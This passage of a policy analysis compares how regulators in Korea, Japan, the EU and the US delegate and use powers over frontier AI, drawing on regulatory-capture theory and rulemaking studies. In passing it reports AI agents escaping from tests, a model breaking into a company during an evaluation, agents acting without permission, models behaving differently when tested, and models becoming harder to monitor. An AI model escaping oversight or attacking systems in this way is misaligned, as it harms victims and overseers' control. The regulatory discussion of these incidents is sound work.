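Stigler was thinking mostly of industries that want regulation, because licences and quotas keep competitors out. Critics of delegation in AI fear nearly the reverse, that companies will get a rule weakened, in its wording or its enforcement, below what the legislature intended or the public interest requires. Carpenter and Moss (2014) call this corrosive capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They think deregulation is more likely to be corrosive capture when an agency does it than when elected legislators do,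 because voters have not endorsed the agency's decision.

Officials also need information that only the companies have, and regular contact can change how they think. In a chapter of the same book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see problems as the industry sees them, perhaps without noticing. A regulator who thinks independently may still fear a lawsuit or political retaliation.

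Exemptions are the easiest concession for officials to make. The company that receives one knows exactly what it is worth, while the people the rule would have protected may never hear of it. An official can even exempt a whole industry by not issuing a notice or not opening an investigation, which leaves critics no document to challenge.

### Influence is easier to suspect than to prove

Because the theory of regulatory capture is so plausible, people tend to diagnose capture whenever an industry does well. To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss require an account of the public interest that others could refute, and evidence that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. They also require evidence that the industry deliberately pushed for this shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

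Richard Olney's 1892 letter to a railroad president, one of the most quoted documents in the field, doesn't meet this standard. Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised against seeking the repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission. He wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter records one interested observer's prediction, not what the commission actually decided.

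Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that statutes can serve as a measure of the public interest. The National Assembly presumably meant Article 32 to cover at least some models, and it covers none, so by this measure Korea's safety duty has arguably drifted from the public interest. But there is no good evidence that developers caused the drift. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, in The Regulatory Review, notes that laziness, short-sightedness and incompetence can also produce policies that favour an industry. A government's sincere wish for growth can do the same.

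Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. They call it weak if industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves some, and they suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If companies persuade a ministry to weaken a rule so that it loses a third of its benefit, parliament should protect the rule-making better rather than give up the other two-thirds.

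### Why officials might tighten them

Legislatures delegate mainly to use officials' expertise, according to Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*. Delegation also makes it easier to act. In 2015, American federal agencies issued 3,410 rules through the standard procedure of publishing a draft and inviting comments. That was about 30 for every law Congress passed that year, and more than even a very diligent Congress could have produced itself.

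Blame may matter more than expertise. After an accident, a minister who left a power unused cannot blame parliament for failing to grant it. In 1968 an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) reports that the federal Bureau of Mines, which had usually proposed three or four rules a year, proposed 11 in 1970, 21 in 1971 and 12 in 1972.

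After the disaster, the bureau acted on more than its old powers. Congress passed a mine safety act in 1969 that told the government to develop and improve safety standards, and Yackee and Yackee think the act was the most likely cause of the burst. Japan's ministers are following the same sequence with AI, in which a shock comes first, then a statute, then the rules. The case for delegating in advance depends on officials responding to a shock without waiting for a new statute.

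### Who changes American rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006) looked for a bias towards business in over 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001, which had drawn almost 1,700 comments. They compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between the draft and the final version. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew with business's share of the comments.

These rules drew fewer than 60 comments each on average, so most were probably obscure. A rule on frontier AI, by contrast, would attract journalists, rival developers and thousands of worried citizens. Because the study's comparison starts with published drafts, it also misses whatever companies had settled with officials beforehand.

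Important American rules also go through a review office in the White House. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that had been through this review. Lobbying was associated with changes to the text, and changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. In later work covering 2005 to 2011, they found that rules lobbied at this stage changed by 18 percent on average, even though the agencies had considered the texts finished.

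An advocacy group found that 65 percent of the people who attended meetings with the review office represented regulated industries, while 12 percent represented public interest groups (Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*). Rules discussed at these meetings were 29 percent more likely to change, but lobbyists choose the rules they care about, and some of those would have changed anyway.

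More recent work suggests that other groups have a better chance of influencing rules. Maraam Dwidar, whose research features in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, finds that agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of quite different organisations. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, finds that support from members of Congress also helps, but legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

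Stigler was therefore largely right about who influences the rules. But these studies compare a draft with the final text, or measure how much of the text changed, so they don't show whether the country ended up with stricter rules than before. If an agency proposes a new safety duty and industry persuades it to drop half of it, the agency has still tightened the law.

### Does procedure stop them acting?

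Many American lawyers believe that courts, presidents and Congress have imposed so many requirements on rulemaking that agencies act slowly or give up. They call this "ossification" and usually date it from the mid-1970s. For their 2012 article, Yackee and Yackee collected all 2,792 rules that the Department of the Interior proposed under the standard procedure between 1950 and 1990 and matched them with the final rules.

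| Interior Department proposals | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Finished within about 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Finished within a year | About 90% | About 65% |

The department also issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period than it had between 1955 and 1975. So the new requirements did not stop it from making rules, though they may well have slowed it. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010), which covers all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, even suggests that procedural constraints can speed rules up, at least while a proposal is still recent. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee 2025), which surveys 1,460 agency leaders in all 50 states, suggests that state agencies also issue many rules.

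Other studies had reached similar results. A review of the 2010 article on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, cites two of them. A 1992 study of 150 environmental rules found hardly any link between White House review and delay. A study of 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies found that the agencies mostly still got what they wanted.

Richard Pierce, a law professor, was not persuaded. In GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he argues that the people who know the agencies best should judge when rulemaking takes too long, and that a great many of them consider the delays a serious problem. Counting rules also gives a minor change to hunting regulations the same weight as a major safety standard. Yackee and Yackee admit that they can't observe controversial rules that officials decided not to propose.

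The Interior Department's rules on endangered species are probably the part of its data most relevant to frontier AI, because they combine difficult science with strong political feelings. The department finished slightly less than 60 percent of them within a year. Even an agency that performed well by Interior's standards could be too slow for frontier AI, where a fixed compute threshold can lose much of its reach within a year.

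### Five powers and what officials did with them

Long records show the direction of change better than comment studies do. The five powers below differ greatly, but each comes from a legislature or a treaty and lets its holder change binding rules without a new statute or treaty.

| Power | What it allows | What officials did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustments, since 1989 | Stricter or looser limits on chemicals already in the treaty | Seven rounds of adjustments, mostly tightening |
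| US air quality standards, since 1970 | Stricter or looser limits | Ozone limit: tightened three times, loosened once, kept twice |
| US temporary drug scheduling, since 1984 | Temporary bans | Banned a whole family of fentanyl-like drugs in 39 days |
| Japanese drug designation, since 2007 | Bans by ministerial order | From about 30 substances to more than 1,300 in seven years |
| Korean regulatory sandbox, since 2019 | Temporary exemptions | 632 approvals in three years |

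The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can be changed by amendment or adjustment. An amendment can add new chemicals, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. Adjustments, which can only change the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, bind every party about six months after formal notification. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries.

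At a meeting in London on 29 June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted both an adjustment and an amendment. The adjustment took effect in March 1991, after about eight months, while the amendment took more than 25 months. The original treaty had required a 50 percent cut in CFCs, the main ozone-destroying gases, by the late 1990s. The 1990 adjustment required a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. The latest round of adjustments, in 2018, loosened the rules slightly by allowing some niche uses of a related group of chemicals.

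The American record on air pollution is less consistent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first limits in 1971. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required it to review them every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee. The EPA loosened the limit for ozone, which is harmful at ground level, in 1979 and kept the looser limit in 1993. It then tightened the limit in 1997, 2008 and 2015, and left it unchanged in 2020. The annual limit for fine particles fell from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

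The EPA often missed its five-year deadline, but the deadline gave outsiders grounds to sue. The American Lung Association won a court order that led to the 1997 particle limits. The limit for lead stayed the same for thirty years until a lawsuit from Missouri forced a review, and in 2008 the agency cut it by 90 percent.

Presidents of both parties have resisted stricter air pollution limits. In September 2011, President Obama told the EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone rule while the White House was reviewing it. In November 2025, under President Trump, the agency asked a federal court to annul the particle limit it had set in 2024. If the court agreed, the agency could return to the old limit without making a new scientific case for it.

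The drug powers are faster. Chemists can sell a slightly altered version of a banned drug legally until the government bans that too, so a law that lists drugs by name soon goes out of date. Since 1984 the US attorney general has been able to ban a substance temporarily, after 30 days' notice, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which exercises this power, announced on 29 December 2017 that it would ban all unapproved chemical relatives of fentanyl, an opioid that causes tens of thousands of deaths a year. The ban took effect on 6 February 2018. Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in July 2025.

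After finding the same problem with listing drugs one at a time, Japan's health ministry began to designate whole chemical families in 2013, which accounts for most of the increase in the table. On 24 June 2014 a driver who had taken a still-legal drug hit pedestrians near Ikebukuro station in Tokyo, killing one. The ministry used an emergency procedure to designate two substances, and the ban took effect on 25 July, 31 days after the crash.

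Korea's sandbox, by contrast, loosens rules. A company wanting to sell something that existing rules forbid or don't foresee can apply for an exemption of up to two years, renewable once. In January 2022 the government counted 632 approvals since the scheme began, and said it had changed the underlying rules in 129 of those cases. Japan has had a similar scheme since 2018. Companies used it to test electric scooters on university campuses, and since July 2023 Japanese law has let people aged 16 and over ride certain scooters without a licence.

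Some of these exemptions were surely sensible, because the old rules were not written with the new products in mind. But Korea has also turned the idea into a general principle, "permit first, regulate afterwards". Since 2019 its Framework Act on Administrative Regulations has required ministries to consider permissive kinds of rule first when they regulate products based on new technology. A 2023 draft of the AI Basic Act also contained the principle, but the National Human Rights Commission and civic groups objected, and the Assembly left it out of the final act.

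### What the tightening cases have in common

These are five selected cases, some of them known because they worked. Powers that officials never used leave few records, so the cases cannot show how often delegation leads to stricter rules. They are more useful for working out what makes officials act.

Much of the difference comes from the powers officials are given. Officials who can only ban things will produce a record of bans, and officials who run a sandbox will produce a record of exemptions. The drug cases therefore show that officials can act quickly, but not that they prefer strict rules. The ozone treaty and the air quality standards are better evidence, because their limits could move either way and mostly became stricter.

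Both of those powers come with a duty to review existing limits. The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to assess their controls at least every four years in light of current science, and the Clean Air Act requires a review every five years. Neither obliges anyone to tighten a limit, but once the evidence has been reviewed, regulators need an argument for keeping an outdated one. American courts can enforce the Clean Air Act duty, and the thirty years without a new lead limit suggest that the duty has much less effect until somebody sues.

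Visible harm helps tighten rules, as the Ikebukuro crash shows, but measured harm may be enough. Epidemiologists could show that death rates rise with fine-particle pollution, and the agency could set a limit, even though nobody can identify a particular person killed by an extra microgram. Such a finding also protects officials, who can tell an angry industry that the evidence left them little choice.

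Industry was also weaker, or less united, in the tightening cases. Makers of new street drugs do not usually lobby. But when the Drug Enforcement Administration announced in August 2016 that it would ban the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that many Americans take openly for pain, users and sellers protested and the agency withdrew the plan within seven weeks. With the ozone treaty, part of the industry changed sides. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the substitutes. A follower of Stigler could call the phase-out capture because DuPont benefited, but the public gained as well, and Carpenter and Moss's standard requires more evidence than a benefit to the company.

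### Where frontier AI fits

Korea's power over frontier models can be used to loosen or tighten the rules, like the power over air quality, but in most other respects it looks more like the sandbox. A few identifiable companies benefit when officials are lenient, while the possible victims don't know they would be the ones harmed. The minister doesn't have to revise the criteria in response to any scientific finding. The ministry's main decision about enforcement so far has been to suspend it.

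The Hugging Face break-in was a fair test of the idea that blame makes officials act. By early December, Korea's science minister had still not announced wider criteria. The victim was an American company, and no Korean official had to answer for the attack. An incident that shut down a hospital in Busan would probably lead to a notice within weeks, much as the Ikebukuro crash led to a ban, but the rule would come after the harm.

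Tests of dangerous capabilities could do for AI what epidemiology did for air pollution, because they measure a risk before anyone can count victims. The science behind these tests is much younger, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. But if a minister had to hold a review, it could already start from findings like the British institute's count of agents acting without permission.

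A split in the industry would also help. Anthropic has asked for binding rules in Japan, which recalls DuPont's change of course. But DuPont had a substitute to sell, while no AI developer has yet shown that it can offer a model that is safer than its rivals' and just as capable. Even a company that wants stricter rules therefore has less to gain from them than DuPont did.

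## How does the EU AI Act adapt, compared with a framework statute?

Unlike a framework statute, the EU AI Act sets most duties and penalties in its own text. It has 113 articles and took over three years to pass, but it leaves more about frontier models to later instruments than its length suggests. Article 55 sets out the main safety duties in a few lines. Developers must evaluate their models and test them adversarially, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission, and protect the models against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, can change many of the related rules without a new law, including the compute threshold that triggers these duties.

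### Who has to follow the safety rules

The duties apply to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that are as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines require it to base the argument on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

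This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3's training compute was 46 times the European threshold, so xAI would have to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. Korea's ministry could leave the same model out of its rules without explaining why.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel (Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of users, scalability and access to tools (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024), as well as the model's size, training data and benchmark results. The Commission can amend these criteria too. The European Parliament and national governments cannot veto a designation, because it is a decision about one model. The developer can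 ask for a reassessment only after six months.

The Commission's power to designate models solves part of the problem that a fixed threshold creates. If better algorithms let a developer match a 2026 frontier model with 4 x 10^24 FLOP, the Commission could still designate the new model. Korea's minister could not, though Kim Sung-won's bill would create a similar power.

But the Commission can designate a model under the European test only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. By the time a small developer can reproduce a dangerous capability that the leading models had in 2026, the most advanced models will be well ahead. The Commission would then have to rely on the model's impact, but a model that helps a few people build a weapon may have very few users.

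Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has 60 independent experts and first met before enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. An alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk, but does not require any of these steps. Still, officials who had ignored a written warning would find it hard to claim after an accident that they had not known of the risk. Korea's Article 32 gives no outside body a similar role.

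### A threshold that nobody has changed

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change or supplement parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, objects.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could require changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the law aims to cover only the most advanced models. The Commission leaned towards that aim in its 2024 answers, where it described the purpose of an update as continuing to single out those models.

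The Commission normally publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of comment before adopting it. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council then each have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members to object and the Council needs a qualified majority, so one or two large countries cannot stop a change alone. If both say early that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner. A new threshold would therefore usually take about four months from a finished draft, or seven if either institution asked for more time.

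The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the period renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension, and either can revoke the power at any time.

Governments have been asking for a new threshold since at least mid-2025. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. An internal note from early 2026 made a review of the threshold one of the Commission's priorities for the year, but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk and to codes of practice, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis,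 2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported, though tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. By early December there was apparently still no delegated act.

Inaction has left the frontier category empty in Korea, while in Europe it brings more models under the rules each year, including some that are far from the frontier. The governments that pressed for a change wanted a higher threshold, so the Commission's slowness has so far preserved the stricter rule, but it also means the AI Office has to divide its attention among more developers.

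A higher threshold could still be a good idea if the Commission also designated smaller models that are unusually dangerous. The low priority given to the systemic-risk criteria is therefore more worrying than the unchanged threshold.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds detail to the act's duties, much as notices and guidelines do in Korea. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, academics and civil society groups. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the act's deadline. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other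 way that it complies with the act.

The Commission's guidelines, published eight days later, also added a compute threshold for general-purpose models, which the act defines only in words. Models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP are likely to qualify if they can generate language, images or video. The Commission didn't need a delegated act because the guidelines only state how it will interpret the law, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

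In practice the code can change what companies have to do. In November 2026, sixteen months after the code was published, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires an evaluation but does not specify who carries it out. The demand for independent evaluators comes from the code, which allows exceptions, so the commissioner was treating part of a voluntary document as a legal duty.

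This makes the code a fairly quick way to tighten the rules, as long as the companies cooperate. The EU gave up one means of forcing them in July 2026, when Regulation 2026/1744 removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act (a rule the Commission adopts with a committee of national officials). The regulation's stated reason was that codes have limited legal effect anyway. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

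Article 56(9) gives the Commission a stronger power to write common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds a code of practice inadequate. Those rules would bind every developer concerned. But the AI Office would first have to declare that a code it had helped to produce was inadequate.

### What only a new law can change

Delegated acts can move the threshold, update the criteria for designation and revise the lists of documents that developers must keep. Codes and common rules can spell out how to evaluate a model or report an incident. None of these instruments can add a new kind of duty, such as a licence before release, or raise the highest fine, or postpone the dates on which duties begin.

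They also cannot extend the act to models still in testing. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the act did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during the test but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

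The official's reading makes practical sense, since a model that attacks a European company has plainly left the laboratory. But it interprets a law about products on the market broadly, and a court may reject it. Even if the Commission is right, the duties would begin only when the model escapes, which is too late to prevent the escape. Japan's planned amendment may have the same gap.

Article 112 requires the Commission to look for such problems on a schedule. Every year it must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must evaluate the AI Office by August 2028, and the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. These reviews can lead to a proposal for a new law, but they change nothing by themselves. They also set no date for reviewing the compute threshold, which changes only if the Commission decides that a change is "necessary".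 The Commission must, however, report on its delegated powers about nine months before their first five-year term ends, around November 2028, when the threshold will be about five years old.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. In May 2026 it still depended on companies to voluntarily give it access to their models. OpenAI had offered to let it use GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

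On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A draft regulation on procedure covers how the Commission's evaluators would access models, including through their weights and source code, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

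The highest fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is more. The 7 percent figure in some press reports applies to banned practices. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of 600 million euros, tens of thousands of times the Korean maximum. The Commission can also fine a company for breaching its duties, whereas Korea's ministry would fine it only for ignoring an order, and the Japanese plan has the same limit.

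The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

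The document's title, "Simple request for information", is misleading because the developer must answer. Requests about general-purpose models come under Article 91, which makes a reply compulsory and allows fines for incomplete or misleading ones. Under another part of the act, companies may ignore a "simple" request about an AI system. Japan's government could neither compel answers nor issue fines when some companies declined to cooperate with its Article 16 inquiries.

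In October the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, after earlier refusing to identify any company, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

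Virkkunen's explanation shows that legal powers don't ensure that regulators know what is happening. Companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the act requires, and Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their July disclosures before making them public. Yet in November Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Requests for information are of little use when companies themselves do not know what their agents are doing, which she said is sometimes the case.

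The Commission is therefore trying to rely less on what developers tell it. In September it was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, but did not say which models it would receive.

In an open letter that Uuk describes, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also objected that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as their training compute. This is a fair criticism of the 10^25 presumption, because the AI Office may never notice a developer that understates its compute.

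On 9 November Virkkunen spoke of investigations only as a possible next step, although some newspapers called the autumn requests an investigation. By early December the Commission had apparently designated no model below the threshold and fined no developer under these rules. Four months is a short time for a first case, and EU competition cases often take years. Korea's ministry had held its powers for about six months longer than the Commission and had promised not to use them.

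### The legislature loosens its own law

The EU has made its largest change to the AI Act so far by passing another law. On 19 November 2025 the Commission presented its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal mainly sought to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. These rules are separate from the duties on frontier models.

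Parliament and the Council had little time to agree on changes before the main rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Their talks overran in late April because of a dispute over products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a compromise in May, and Parliament adopted it on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline and 250 days after the proposal.

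The amending law moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. It also simplified registration, took machinery out of the main high-risk regime and reduced the burden on medium-sized companies. It weakened a duty already in force, although an online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, claims that it rolled back nothing of the kind. Since February 2025 companies had had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

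The official defence of the delay is that companies could not have complied on time. The standards bodies were late, and many member states had not set up supervisory authorities. Prabhakar and colleagues also note that the European model depends on finished standards and on institutions with enough capacity. Without a standard, a manufacturer has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means, and may pay for the wrong tests. For most of the companies affected, a delay was reasonable.

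The delay was less reasonable as a way of running a law, because the EU had set the dates in 2024 without making sure that the standards would be ready first. Under the original proposal for the delay, the rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and at the latest on the two dates now in the law. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which give companies certainty and prevent the Commission from starting the rules early. But if the standards are late again, there will be pressure for another delay.

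According to Schwab and colleagues, the critic Anton Leicht sees repeated delays as a sign that the act has faltered and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The Omnibus is stronger evidence for the first claim than for the second, because it left the duties on frontier models in Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, and enforcement began on time.

It even made some rules stricter. The AI Office can now inspect company premises in the EU when it supervises products that developers build on their own models, such as ChatGPT. From 2 December 2026 the law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission's proposal did not include that ban. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over such images made with its chatbot Grok. The scandal led Parliament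 and the Council to write the ban into the law within six months, about as fast as they had responded to the industry's approaching deadline.

As in Korea, the legislature has been quicker to amend the law than the executive has been to use its delegated power. The whole Omnibus took about eight months, while the Commission has been considering a new compute threshold for at least sixteen months.

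### Europe and Korea compared

| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP in the act | The President sets 10^26 FLOP by decree, and the minister adds criteria |
| Procedure | Delegated act | Decree with cabinet approval, or a notice from the minister |
| Minimum time from a finished draft | Usually about four months | About two months for a decree, one or two for a notice |
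| Who can veto a change | Parliament or the Council, each alone | The cabinet for a decree, nobody outside the ministry for a notice |
| Models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them | Out of reach without a new law |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about US$20,300) |
| Done by early December 2026 | Information requests from August, but apparently no new threshold, designation or fine | No model in the category, and enforcement paused |

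Korea's government can change its threshold in about half the time the EU needs. Most of the difference comes from the three months that Parliament and the Council have to object, which delays both increases and decreases. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^27 FLOP to please national governments, a majority of Parliament could stop it, whereas Korea's National Assembly would have to pass a law to block a similar change. The two extra months matter less than they seem to when a new danger appears, because the Commission can designate a single model immediately and publish a new general threshold later.

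The difference in results has little to do with which regulators want AI to grow. The Commission also promotes the industry, and in June 2026 it appointed a special envoy for industrial AI. But the EU AI Act gives it less room to do nothing. The duties apply automatically above 10^25 FLOP, so leniency requires a decision that somebody can challenge. In Korea, a model must also meet the minister's criteria before the rules apply.

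The EU can act fastest by using its existing rules. If a developer fails to control a serious risk, the Commission can order it to reduce the risk or take the model off the EU market, without approval from Parliament or the Council. The first company to receive such an order will probably challenge it in the EU courts. If the case involves a model that escaped from a test, the company's obvious first argument will be that the act did not yet apply to the model.

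## How far would United States courts let an agency go?

An American developer ordered to test or withdraw a model could raise more arguments in court than a developer in Europe could. It could argue that Congress had no right to give the agency that power, that Congress never gave it, or that the agency misread the law. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has strengthened most of these arguments.

Much depends on how Congress writes the law, as two hypothetical statutes show. The short one only orders an agency to "ensure frontier AI is safe". The detailed one defines the covered models by training compute and test results, and names cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as the risks. It also lists the measures the agency may impose, including tests before release, and sets criteria for changing the compute threshold. Suppose the agency issues the same rule under each statute, forbidding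 developers to release a covered model until they have completed certain safety tests and filed the results.

### Can Congress hand over the power?

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give it away. But since 1928 the Supreme Court has accepted delegations if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever uses the power. The test is lenient, and the Court has used it to strike down federal law in only two cases, both in 1935. In 2001 it upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's power to set air quality limits "requisite to protect the public health", but added that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates a larger power.

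Opponents of delegation hoped to revive the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress had set no maximum, and the challengers argued that the commission could therefore tax as much as it liked. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. She found that Congress had done both. It required contributions "sufficient" for the subsidies, which meant the commission could collect no more than they needed, and it described who could receive the subsidies and for what.

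The detailed statute would pass this test easily. The short one would probably pass too, but judges might read it narrowly to avoid the constitutional problem. Four justices did this in 1980, in a case about the workplace safety agency's strict limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. They reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk and that the agency had to find a significant risk before setting a limit, partly because a broader reading might have made the delegation unconstitutional. That requirement would be awkward for frontier AI, since regulators would test a model to find out whether it poses a significant risk. The detailed statute avoids the difficulty by allowing tests before anyone has proved the danger.

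### Did Congress mean to give so much?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic or political importance. The EPA had tried to move the country away from coal by using its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that these words were too vague to authorise such a large change.

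An earlier case from the same year is closer to the short statute. The Court refused to read a power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" as permission for a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people, according to the law textbook update *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (May and Myers, 2026).

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the major questions doctrine again in February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets presidents "regulate" importation. Six justices held that the law does not authorize tariffs, but only three of them (John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett) relied on the doctrine. These three also rejected exceptions to it for emergencies and foreign affairs. The other three in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the law's words was enough.

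Lawyers disagree about what this did to the doctrine. May and Myers call it "reinvigorated", while The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) calls it "more tenuous". Del Terzo's *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (2026) considers its future far from settled.

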